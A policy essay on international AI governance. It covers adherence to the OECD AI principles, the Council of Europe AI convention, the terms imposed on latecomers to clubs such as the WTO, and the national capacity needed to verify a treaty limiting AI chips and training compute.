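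For many governments, access to American technology is probably the largest attraction. The European Commission wanted the United States to confirm that the European Union could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, Agence Europe reports. Yet in June, the month the Union signed, the US Department of Commerce made the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to The National. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative told the newspaper that protecting critical technology was compatible with the coalition's aims. Members therefore remain dependent on decisions Washington makes alone.

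## Non-binding AI principles as a first step

The statement on AI that 35 countries signed in June 2026 had a precedent. Since 2019, governments have been able to endorse the OECD's AI principles without accepting any legal duty. Supporters of such texts hope that states that endorse principles now will accept binding rules later. A binding AI treaty has been open for signature since 2024, so we can check whether the states that endorsed the principles are the ones joining it.

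### Adhering to the OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out the principles. A state outside the OECD becomes an adherent by formally endorsing them. The Council invites all non-adherents to do this and lists no conditions for entry. A candidate for OECD membership, by contrast, faces years of review by some 25 committees.

Adherents agree to promote five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe. The people who build or run it should be accountable for how it works. Adherents also agree to invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. None of this is legally binding, but the OECD describes a recommendation as a political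 commitment and expects adherents to do their best.

The recommendation does not require adherents to report individually. An OECD committee must report to the Council on how the principles are working, first by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and then at least every ten years. The OECD also invites governments twice a year to describe their new AI policies. By January 2024 it had collected 1,020 policies from 70 jurisdictions, according to its own review of the principles (OECD (2024)). At least 23 of these jurisdictions had not adhered, so a state can do the same reporting without adhering. The review concludes that adherents are implementing the principles, and notes that 41 of them have a national AI strategy. But it relies mostly on what governments report about themselves, and some might have written a strategy without the principles.

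When the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, its 36 members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019)). Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, and the other four are candidates. These six states probably endorsed the principles as part of a wider effort to get closer to the organisation, so their endorsement may be weak evidence of their views on AI.

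By December 2023 the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Union had brought the total to 47 by May 2024, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, still gives 47. Saudi Arabia has presumably adhered since then, because in February 2026 it joined a partnership that requires new members to do so. Growth has been slow for a commitment that requires so little, with only four states adhering between the launch and the end of 2023.

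One reason may be that governments could support much the same ideas through the G20, whose leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the OECD's version by the end of 2023.

The OECD's Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. The revised text covers deliberate misuse and disinformation. It also recommends that people be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, though only "as appropriate".

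### The Global Partnership on AI

Adherence is also a condition for joining the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which governments and more than 500 experts work on AI policy. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in 2020. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, which brought in all OECD members and raised the total to 44 countries, according to the OECD. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

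The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions for new members. A country must adhere to the principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts on the subject. Members must keep meeting these conditions, and each pays €20,000 a year.

A country applies by emailing the secretariat. If it passes a preliminary check, it may be invited to fill in an application form, which goes to all the members, and to attend meetings while they consider the application. The members decide by consensus.

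This procedure combines published criteria with a veto. The requirement to adhere is easy to check, but members can disagree about what counts as promoting AI grounded in human rights. They admitted Saudi Arabia although human-rights groups often criticise its government, so they do not seem to apply the human-rights condition strictly. India, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the merged partnership from the start, although none was on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023. Newcomers therefore seem to face a condition that some existing members did not have to meet.

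The partnership gives its members a say in its work programme and publications, a modest club benefit. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered to the principles but do not belong to the partnership.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The binding step is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an AI system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to an authority. Parties must also have a way to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use where appropriate.

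Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, but it will not be a court and cannot impose penalties.

Governments must also address the risks that other private companies create, but here they can choose either to apply the treaty's principles to the companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The European Union and Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell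 (2025) expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

The Council's 46 member states, the European Union and eleven other states that took part in the negotiations can sign without an invitation. Any other state needs one, as under the Budapest Convention. A party from outside the Council must help pay for monitoring (Council of Europe (2025)).

The Council cannot invite anyone until the treaty is in force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories by 23 October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the waiting period after the fifth ratification meant the treaty could not take effect before February 2027. Until it does, states such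 as Brazil, Singapore and South Korea cannot join.

Two years is not unusually long to wait. The Budapest Convention also needed five ratifications, and it took more than two years to get them.

### Whether adherents go on to sign

Ten of the treaty's 21 signatories had adhered to the OECD principles: Canada, the European Union, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. This overlap is weak evidence that the principles led them to the treaty, because the other eleven signatories had not adhered and the count leaves out adherents that could have signed but didn't.

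The table covers the 58 governments that can sign without an invitation. Adherents are the 47 that the OECD reported in May 2024, seven of which cannot yet join the treaty. The European Union's member states have a separate row because none has signed individually. This is presumably because the Union signed and ratified the treaty on matters within its powers.

| Group | Able to sign | Signed | Ratified |
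|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent states outside the European Union | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Other states outside the European Union | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| The European Union itself (an adherent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its member states (24 of them adherents) | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the European Union, adherents were slightly less likely to sign than other states. The gap is only two states, too small to show that adherence discourages signing, but there is no sign here that adherence encourages signing. Many of the signatories that were not adherents had a different reason to sign. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia are all candidates to join the European Union, which supports the treaty.

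Even if adherents had signed the treaty more often, this would not prove that the principles were the cause. A government that wants AI rules based on human rights is likely to endorse the principles and sign the treaty for the same reason. The timing also does not suggest that one led to the other. The Council of Europe began studying whether a treaty was feasible in 2019, the year the OECD adopted its principles, without waiting to see how they worked.

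There is better evidence that the principles influenced the treaty's wording. The treaty's definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's, except that it refers to outputs that "may" rather than "can" influence their surroundings. The negotiators also drew on two non-binding texts from 2023, the G7's statement on the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Agreed language can save negotiators time, but it does not give a government a reason to ratify the resulting treaty.

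### From soft law to hard law

Political scientists call non-binding commitments soft law and binding ones hard law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that soft law is easier to agree on because governments give up less control and can learn about a problem before they commit. Soft law can lead to hard law, but they think it is often worth having for its own sake.

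Abbott and Snidal's *Pathways to International Cooperation* (2004) describes three ways cooperation can develop. States can start with a broad but shallow framework treaty and deepen it. They can start with a demanding agreement among a few states and admit others later, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. Or they can start with soft law and make it binding later. These can overlap. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty followed the OECD's soft law and is itself a framework that its parties can add to.

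The OECD's work against foreign bribery is an example of soft law that became binding. In 1994 the OECD recommended that its members take steps to deter companies from bribing foreign officials. In 1996 it recommended that they stop letting companies deduct such bribes from taxable income. Governments signed a binding convention in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 1999. Parties must make foreign bribery a crime and let other parties review how they enforce the law.

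The recommendations were only part of the reason for the convention. The United States had banned its own companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and those companies complained of losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. The American government therefore had a strong commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone. *Values and Interests* (Abbott and Snidal, 2002) attributes the convention to both these interests and moral pressure from campaigners. Without a powerful government behind them, the recommendations might not have led to a treaty. People also cite this case because a treaty followed, so we can't infer from it how often recommendations lead to treaties.

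The European Union is now in a somewhat similar position to the United States in the 1990s. It already has a detailed AI law, the AI Act, so it has a reason to want other governments to accept similar rules. It plans to carry out the treaty mainly through the Act, and ratifying therefore required little further change. By the measure Downs and colleagues proposed, this means the treaty has little depth for the Union, the only party that has ratified it.

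### Endorsement as a substitute

The opposing view is that an easy commitment can replace a demanding one. A government that has endorsed international principles can tell its voters that it is acting on AI, and may then feel less pressure to accept binding rules. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh makes a related argument about signing the Council of Europe's treaty, which he calls "expressive hard law". As Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, a government improves its reputation by signing, but the treaty is broad enough that signing does not force it to change its laws immediately. A signatory must still refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose.

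The ratification record fits Jimoh's argument about signing better than the idea that endorsing the principles replaces a treaty. None of the 15 adherent states outside the European Union has ratified, but neither has any of the 15 others, so endorsing the principles cannot be the main reason governments have not ratified.

Portfolio suggests other reasons. Ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws. Governments may also worry that the conference of parties will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors do not accept similar duties. The worry about competitors would be much more serious for an agreement that limited frontier AI, because a state that held back its own companies could lose ground to one that did not.

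### What adherence shows about frontier limits

Neither the principles nor the treaty limits how capable an AI system may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it. The principles encourage governments to invest in AI research. The treaty's exemption for research and development covers much of what happens before a company releases a frontier model. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but it makes that decision itself, and the duty does not extend to training more powerful systems. Neither text provides for inspectors in data centres or records of who holds which chips.

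The United States and the United Kingdom have endorsed the principles and signed the treaty without agreeing to limit any of their AI companies' training, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept such a limit. China's absence from both lists is no better evidence that it would refuse one, because the treaty's rules do not allow it to sign and the principles contain no limit.

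## Rules that latecomers did not write

States that later join the Council of Europe's AI treaty by invitation will have to accept a text that other governments wrote. A state that must follow rules it had no vote in making is a rule-taker. Governments often choose this role, but the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state may join an agreement willingly and still be worse off than it was before the agreement existed.

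### How a club changes the choice of those outside it

Once a group of states moves ahead, an outsider can no longer keep the status quo and can only join or be left out. Gruber calls the founders' ability to take away the status quo "go-it-alone power".

Suppose a state's position is worth 5 to it before a club forms. The members then trade more with one another and less with the state, which lowers the value to 2. Joining would raise it to 3, so the state joins, even though it is still 2 points worse off than before the club formed and would vote to abolish the club if it could.

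An observer who sees only that this state joined cannot tell it from one that gained. In the table, A and B make the same choice for the same immediate benefit.

| State | Before the club | Outside it | Inside it | Decision | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | Joins | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | Joins | +2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 3 | Stays out | +1 |

State C faces a club whose benefits, such as cleaner air, also reach states that don't join. Because their progress makes C better off, the founders have no such power over it and would have to offer it more than 6 to join. Gruber's argument therefore applies only where a club takes something away from outsiders, usually trade or investment.

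The founders can also use their position to impose extra duties on latecomers. If membership on the founders' own terms would be worth 6 to state A, they can add duties that lower that value to 3, and A will still join.

One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada concluded a trade deal in 1988, which left Mexican exporters at a disadvantage in their main market. In 1990 Mexico asked for a deal of its own. Gruber reads this as an attempt to limit the loss caused by the earlier deal. But Mexico may have wanted the agreement anyway, as part of the same liberalisation that took it into the OECD.

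According to Cafruny's (2001) review, Gruber's *Ruling the World* challenges the assumption that cooperation benefits everyone who signs. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions that balance-of-power theory would lead them to resist, but disputes his explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength. Gruber's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how well off a state would be now if the club had never existed. It is easier to find out whether founders demand more of latecomers than of themselves.

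### What the WTO asks of entrants

Article XII of the treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a government join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) explains that members' tariffs have always differed, but the WTO's founders meant its rules of conduct to be the same for all. Article XII still allows members to write extra rules for one entrant.

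Lawyers call such duties "WTO-plus". Countries that joined before China accepted a few, such as a promise to keep reporting on privatisation. Even these led some members to warn in the late 1990s that the organization might end up with two classes of member. Others replied that existing members were still adding commitments of their own.

China's terms went much further. According to the WTO's report on the negotiations, China, an original member of GATT, asked to resume its place there in July 1986 and applied to the WTO in December 1995. It joined in December 2001. Other entrants had signed a standard text of about two pages, but China's ran to 11 pages and nine annexes and incorporated 143 paragraphs from the negotiators' report. The table draws on China's text (WTO, *Accession of the People's Republic of China*, 2001) and Qin's comparison of it with the ordinary rules.

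| Subject | Ordinary members | China | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on exports | Generally free to impose them | Must abolish them, except on listed products | No end date |
| Translating trade laws into a WTO language | No duty | Within 90 days of their taking effect | No end date |
| Reviews of trade policy | Every two, four or six years, or less often for the poorest | Every year for eight years, then a final review | Ten years |
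| Special limits on surging imports | No equivalent | Importers may restrict Chinese goods under a looser test | 12 years |
| Duties on goods sold too cheaply | Importers normally compare prices with those in the exporter's home market | Importers may reject Chinese prices unless producers show that market conditions prevail | 15 years |

Qin looked through hundreds of pages and found no official explanation for these duties, so she tried to work out what could justify them. WTO rules assume that prices and competition guide trade, so China's promise to let markets set most prices brought it closer to what other members already did. She found less justification for the special duties on transparency and courts, because many other members had similar weaknesses. The promises to open China to foreign investment went beyond anything the WTO required, and she attributed them to the interests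 of the major trading powers.

Some of the terms were also impractical. China fell behind on its translations within a year, and the first annual review ended without any conclusion about its compliance.

### China's export duties

The ban on export taxes mattered most in later disputes. It exempted 84 products, which China could tax up to set maximum rates. In 2006, China began taxing exports of other goods whose production used a lot of energy or caused heavy pollution (Jiang, 2020, *'Greening' the WTO Ban on China's Export Duties*).

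The United States, the European Union and Mexico brought a case in 2009 over taxes of 10 to 40 percent on raw materials such as bauxite and zinc. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan brought another, over taxes of 15 to 25 percent on 82 products. Most of these were rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

In the raw-materials case, China did not deny breaking its promise but relied on Article XX of GATT, which excuses some measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. To decide whether Article XX could excuse breaking a promise in an accession agreement, the judges compared two paragraphs of China's terms. The paragraph on the right to trade begins by preserving China's right to regulate trade consistently with WTO law, and in 2009 the WTO's appeal judges had held that this wording let China invoke Article XX. The paragraph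 on export taxes has no such wording and mentions only the list of 84 products and a GATT article on customs fees. The judges concluded that members had not meant to allow any other exception.

China lost again over rare earths. The panel acknowledged that a reading that prevented China from protecting its environment could become absurd, but it thought China had other ways to protect it. One panellist dissented, arguing that if members had meant to remove such an important right, they would have said so. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group, the panel as a whole saw no "cogent reason" to depart from the earlier ruling. China removed the taxes on raw materials in January 2013 and those on rare earths in 2015.

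A founder that had made no such promise could have imposed the same taxes without having to justify them. China's limits on export quantities, which were also at issue, broke a rule that applies to every member. Bronckers and Maskus add in *China–Raw Materials* that China also failed to show that its measures qualified for the conservation exception. Equal terms would therefore have allowed China to keep the taxes, but not the rest of its policy.

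Ten other entrants, including Vietnam, Russia and Kazakhstan, have also accepted special limits on export taxes, so Qin's fear that member-specific rules would spread was partly justified.

### Who pays more, and what they get for it

*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) argues that existing members' exporters largely determine an entrant's terms. In an ordinary trade round, a country with a large market can trade access to it for concessions. An applicant has to open its market without getting new concessions in return. Pelc therefore expects members to demand, and get, deeper tariff cuts from entrants with valuable markets. China fits this pattern, but South Korea's easy entry in 1967 suggests that political friendship can lead members to demand less.

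Harder terms may still benefit the entrant. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, compared countries that joined GATT or the WTO early, automatically, or after rigorous negotiations. They used trade data from 1950 to 2006 and recorded how long each accession took, how many rounds of questions the applicant faced, and what it promised. The countries that opened their economies most in order to join had the largest increases in trade, especially in the first years of membership. Those that did little or nothing to join had no increase.

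This is good evidence that not every demand is a loss to the entrant. It does not show that each demand was worthwhile, because a country can gain from cutting its tariffs and lose from a badly drafted obligation in the same agreement. As with the OECD, some of the extra trade may also come from reforms that governments would have made anyway. Governments also care about more than trade.

China probably resembles state B more than state A. Until it joined the WTO in 2001, its access to the American market on normal terms depended on a yearly decision in Washington, and its trade grew enormously afterward. Its accession is strong evidence that founders can demand more of latecomers, but weaker evidence that latecomers would have preferred that the club not exist.

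### Norway's choice

Norway is bound by many European Union (EU) rules that it cannot vote on, although it could probably have had a vote. The European Economic Area agreement, in force since January 1994, extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It excludes the EU's customs union and its farm and fisheries policies. When the EU passes a law for the single market, a joint committee decides whether to add it to the agreement. An official Norwegian review in 2012 estimated that the country had taken on about three-quarters of EU law and criticised the damage to democracy.

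Norwegian experts can take part when the European Commission prepares a proposal, but Norway has no seat among the ministers or in the parliament that amend the proposal and vote on it. Norway can refuse to adopt a law, but the related part of the agreement may then be suspended, and its companies could lose access to that part of the market. In 2011 the government announced that it would refuse a directive on postal competition. A new government dropped the objection two years later, before the refusal was tested.

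The arrangement's origins fit Gruber's argument fairly well. In the late 1980s the Community's plan for a single market threatened to disadvantage exporters in neighbouring countries. Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, suggested in 1989 that these countries might share in decisions, but withdrew the idea a year later. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the Union in 1995 and gained votes on its rules. Norway's voters rejected membership in 1972 and again in November 1994, the second time by about 52 to 48 percent.

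Successive governments have kept the agreement partly because most of Norway's exports go to the Union, and partly because it lets the country run its own fisheries and protect its farmers. Domestic politics matters as much. Some parties want full membership and others a looser trade deal, but neither side has had the votes, and many of them accept the existing agreement as a second choice. It lets parties that disagree about Europe govern together, although these coalitions do not always last. The Centre Party left the government in January 2025 over three EU energy directives.

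### Why founders refuse to reopen the text

The founders' best defence is that latecomers want the rules partly because the rules are stable. A Norwegian company can sell a machine in Germany without a second set of safety tests because both countries apply the same standard. If Norway could renegotiate the standard on entry, so could the next country, and the company would no longer know which tests its machine had to pass.

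Treaties are also bargains in which one government accepts a clause it dislikes in return for another it wants. If a newcomer reopens one clause, governments that made concessions to get it will want to reopen those concessions. Companies and officials will also put less effort into complying with rules that may change whenever a country joins. The Budapest Convention's founders could make these arguments to India and Brazil, which objected to a text they had not helped write.

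But this defence covers only the rules that everybody follows, not extra duties for one entrant, which make the rules less uniform. Members need a separate reason for those duties, such as a feature of the entrant's economy that the common rules do not deal with. Qin suggests that a rule for any member that meets a stated condition is compatible with equal law, even if few members meet it, but a rule that names one country is not. The WTO's special treatment of developing countries is an example of the first kind.

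### Remedies and their drawbacks

Founders could consult likely entrants while drafting the agreement. They give up little if those states can comment but not vote, and they may discover a clause that would keep an important state out for decades. But founders who badly want a reluctant state to join may soften the text before that state has promised anything, and so lose the advantage of starting small. States whose comments are ignored may also resent the rules more than if nobody had consulted them.

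A scheduled review sets a date on which members must reconsider a latecomer's terms. If they decide by consensus, any one member can prolong a duty that continues until all agree to end it, while the latecomer alone can end a duty that lapses unless all agree to renew it. Members could instead let a large majority renew the duty. Reviews also create uncertainty, and a government may put off costly reforms if it hopes the next review will drop the requirement to make them.

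An automatic end date avoids some of this, if members draft it carefully. Under China's accession terms, one clause on price comparisons expired after 15 years, but the surrounding paragraph remained in place. When the clause expired in December 2016, the United States and the European Union (EU) denied that they now had to accept Chinese prices. China brought a case against the EU, suspended it in 2019 and let it lapse.

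Seats on technical committees give latecomers a say in how members apply the rules without reopening the rules themselves. These seats are most useful to states with experts to send, and Norway's experience suggests that influence fades once a proposal reaches politicians. Formal rights may not be enough either. Johns and Pelc (2014) recount that in 2011 Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Nicaragua, all WTO members, complained that its negotiating meetings were not open to everyone. Cuba had helped found GATT, so being shut out was not only a problem for latecomers. Johns and Pelc also note the argument that larger groups find it harder to reach decisions, which helps explain why members meet in smaller ones.

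Votes could grow with a state's contribution. In the earlier example of five states under a simple majority, the two newcomers and the least ambitious founder lowered the agreement's depth from 9 to 8. If each newcomer started with half a vote, those three would have two of the four votes, short of a majority, so the depth would stay at 9. It would fall to 8 once the newcomers had full votes, unless their preferences had changed by then. The proposed voting limits for new EU members would also delay newcomers' full influence, but they depend on a newcomer's conduct rather than its contribution.

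Members must decide what counts as a contribution, and those that already have votes must accept a smaller share. The International Monetary Fund, where votes depend mainly on how much each member pays in, agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The change took effect only in 2016, because it needed US approval and Congress was slow to give it. A latecomer would be safer with a voting formula in the original treaty than with a promise to negotiate one.

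The most direct remedy is to apply every new duty to the founders as well, perhaps after a few years. WTO members did the opposite with China, stating in the negotiators' report that its commitments were China's alone. Founders that had to accept the same duties would ask for fewer of them, and some of those dropped would be reforms that benefit the entrant, as Allee and Scalera's results suggest. But founders would also have to consider whether each demand was reasonable. The United States could easily have accepted a ban on export taxes, since its constitution already forbids them, but other members would have had to give up a policy they used or might want later.

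## Technical capacity needed to join a verifiable AI agreement

Founders and latecomers can accept the same duties but differ in their ability to carry them out. A government may promise in good faith that nobody on its territory will train a forbidden AI model without knowing who owns chips there. Other members can rely on that promise only if the government can find the chips and let someone check how their owners use them.

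### How members could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two questions: whether the owners of declared chips use them as the state says, and whether the state has large data centres or stocks of chips that it has not declared. The working paper deals with rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The table combines the paper's findings with those of two other verification reports.

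| Source of assurance | What members learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | What a state says it has | Usable now, but members must check them |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are where they should be | Usable now, if the state grants access |
| Technical monitoring of chip use | Whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one | Mostly needs research |
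| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Whether people inside a project know of a violation | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Whether there are signs of undeclared sites | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Technical monitoring could use security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. Some of these security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues do not expect any of the three methods to be reliable against a determined state until researchers make substantial progress. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove to other states how the owner had used them. *Mechanisms to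 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Inspectors, by contrast, could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If an agreement started soon, the legal power to admit inspectors would therefore matter more for a joining state than having advanced equipment of its own.

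### The joining state's tasks

The most detailed list of duties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with deadlines and numerical limits they describe as best guesses. The draft goes much further than most governments are likely to accept at present, but it shows what strict verification would require of a member.

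A member first needs a legal basis for inspections. Under the draft, it must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal request, up to 20 times a year. A government that needs weeks in court to enter a private data centre could not comply. A member also needs laws that make owners report their chips, punish those who don't and protect whistleblowers.

Each party must submit a register of its larger groups of chips within 120 days after the treaty enters into force. The register lists each chip's location, type and serial number, where available, and describes how the chips are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip.

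The state needs a competent national authority to do this work. The draft requires a domestic agency only for its limits on AI research, but a state could hardly keep an accurate register without a similar office. The authority should be independent of the data centres it oversees, especially if the government owns them or is trying to attract investors.

Inspectors and officials may see training code, commercial secrets and personal data. The draft lets inspectors examine this material under supervision, with a record of who has seen it, and forbids them from taking data off a training site. A joining state needs equally strict rules for its own officials. If those officials leaked one company's secrets, other companies and governments would have good reason to withhold information.

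Finally, somebody must be able to judge what a model can do and whether a developer's account of its training is accurate. The draft assigns model testing to a central technical body, so a state could join without a full team of evaluators, though it would still need a few people who understand the results.

### The 16-chip rule

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Any connected group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips in the same building count together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

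Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because of how long a group of chips would take to reach the draft's training limits. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbids those above 10^24. The times below assume that the chips run at half their top speed. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered groups of each size, counted from the start of the agreement.

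| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Second year |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |

The expected times don't match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every group of chips above the threshold. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even a well-organised government might therefore miss the deadline for the smallest groups.

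The threshold largely determines how much capacity a state needs. If members raised it to 1,000, a poor state would have far less to search for, but an unmonitored group just below the limit could reach the forbidden level in 12 days instead of two years. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could allow small unregistered holdings and still govern the most powerful models.

The search would also become harder if training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability. After two years at that rate, members would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to fewer than two to get the same protection. No authority could realistically monitor every group of chips that small, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

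### Three states under the same rule

A state with almost no AI chips might have eight H100s in a server at its main university and four at a hospital in another city. Neither group is above the threshold, so the state's register would be empty. The state would still have to search for larger groups, make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, and admit inspectors if another member raised a credible suspicion. If the university bought two more servers of the same size for the same building, it would have 24 H100s, and the state would have to register them and place them under monitoring. The university could instead keep them in a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely.

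A state might host 50,000 H100-equivalents in data centres owned by foreign companies. The owners can supply most of the information for the register, but the host needs the power to demand it and the staff to check it. At the speeds in the table, these chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, so occasional visits would be of little use and the draft requires continuous monitoring at each site. The companies can leave their chips in place and keep running permitted models.

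Much of the data in these centres would belong to customers in other countries, so the host would also have to agree with the owners and their home governments on what inspectors may see. The host might need to monitor finished models as well as new training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If that has changed, inspectors would have to check what the models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than detecting training.

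A state that makes chips or trains frontier models has the most to do. The draft requires monitoring of new chips from the factory through packaging, sale and installation. A plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track them. For a training run between the two limits, the developer must disclose its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The state must also keep in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the forbidden areas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff.

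| Task | Few chips | Large foreign-owned data centres | Chip-making or frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Probably empty, but the state must search | Tens of thousands of chips, mostly from owners' records | New chips from the factory onward, plus those in use |
| Inspections | Rare, after a credible suspicion | Continuous at each site | Continuous at data centres and chip plants |
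| Confidential data | Very little | Data of foreign companies and their customers | Training code, training data and manufacturing secrets |
| Staff | Officials who can recognise a group above the threshold | Engineers who can check a data centre's records | Specialists in chip production and AI research |

Few states are in the last column. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. So most of the states that need the greatest capacity would probably be founders or have to cooperate from the start.

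### Two precedents for lighter duties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make them. Since 1974 it has offered a Small Quantities Protocol to states with very little of this material. Under the original terms, a state could suspend most of the detailed procedures for these checks if it stayed below set limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium, and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

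The IAEA could do little to check whether a state qualified for the protocol. It could not require a first report on the state's nuclear material or verify one, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. A state that decided to build a reactor did not have to tell the agency until six months before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA's board found that the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too many duties, according to a summary by VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on nuclear non-proliferation.

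The board considered abolishing the protocol but decided in September 2005 to tighten it. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) gives the new terms. A state must report all its nuclear material at the start, accept inspections, and notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The protocol is no longer available to a state that has such a facility or plans one. A state that still qualifies can combine its regular reports into one a year. It must still have a competent, independent authority to control its nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013).

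States that already had the protocol had to agree to the new terms, and many were slow to do so. Of the 76 states with protocols in force in 2005, only seven had accepted the changes by June 2006. Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol only in 2024, although it had been building a research reactor for years. At the end of that year, 15 states still had the old terms, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether such states are using all their nuclear material peacefully. It did draw conclusions for the other 175 states where it applied its checks in 2024, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, a report in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A later IAEA report shows that Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had also accepted the new terms by June 2025.

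The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also adjusts a state's routine duties to its chemical activity. Every member, even one with no chemical industry, must name a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectors and other members. Each must also pass laws against the activities the treaty prohibits. The United States passed its law in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for companies.

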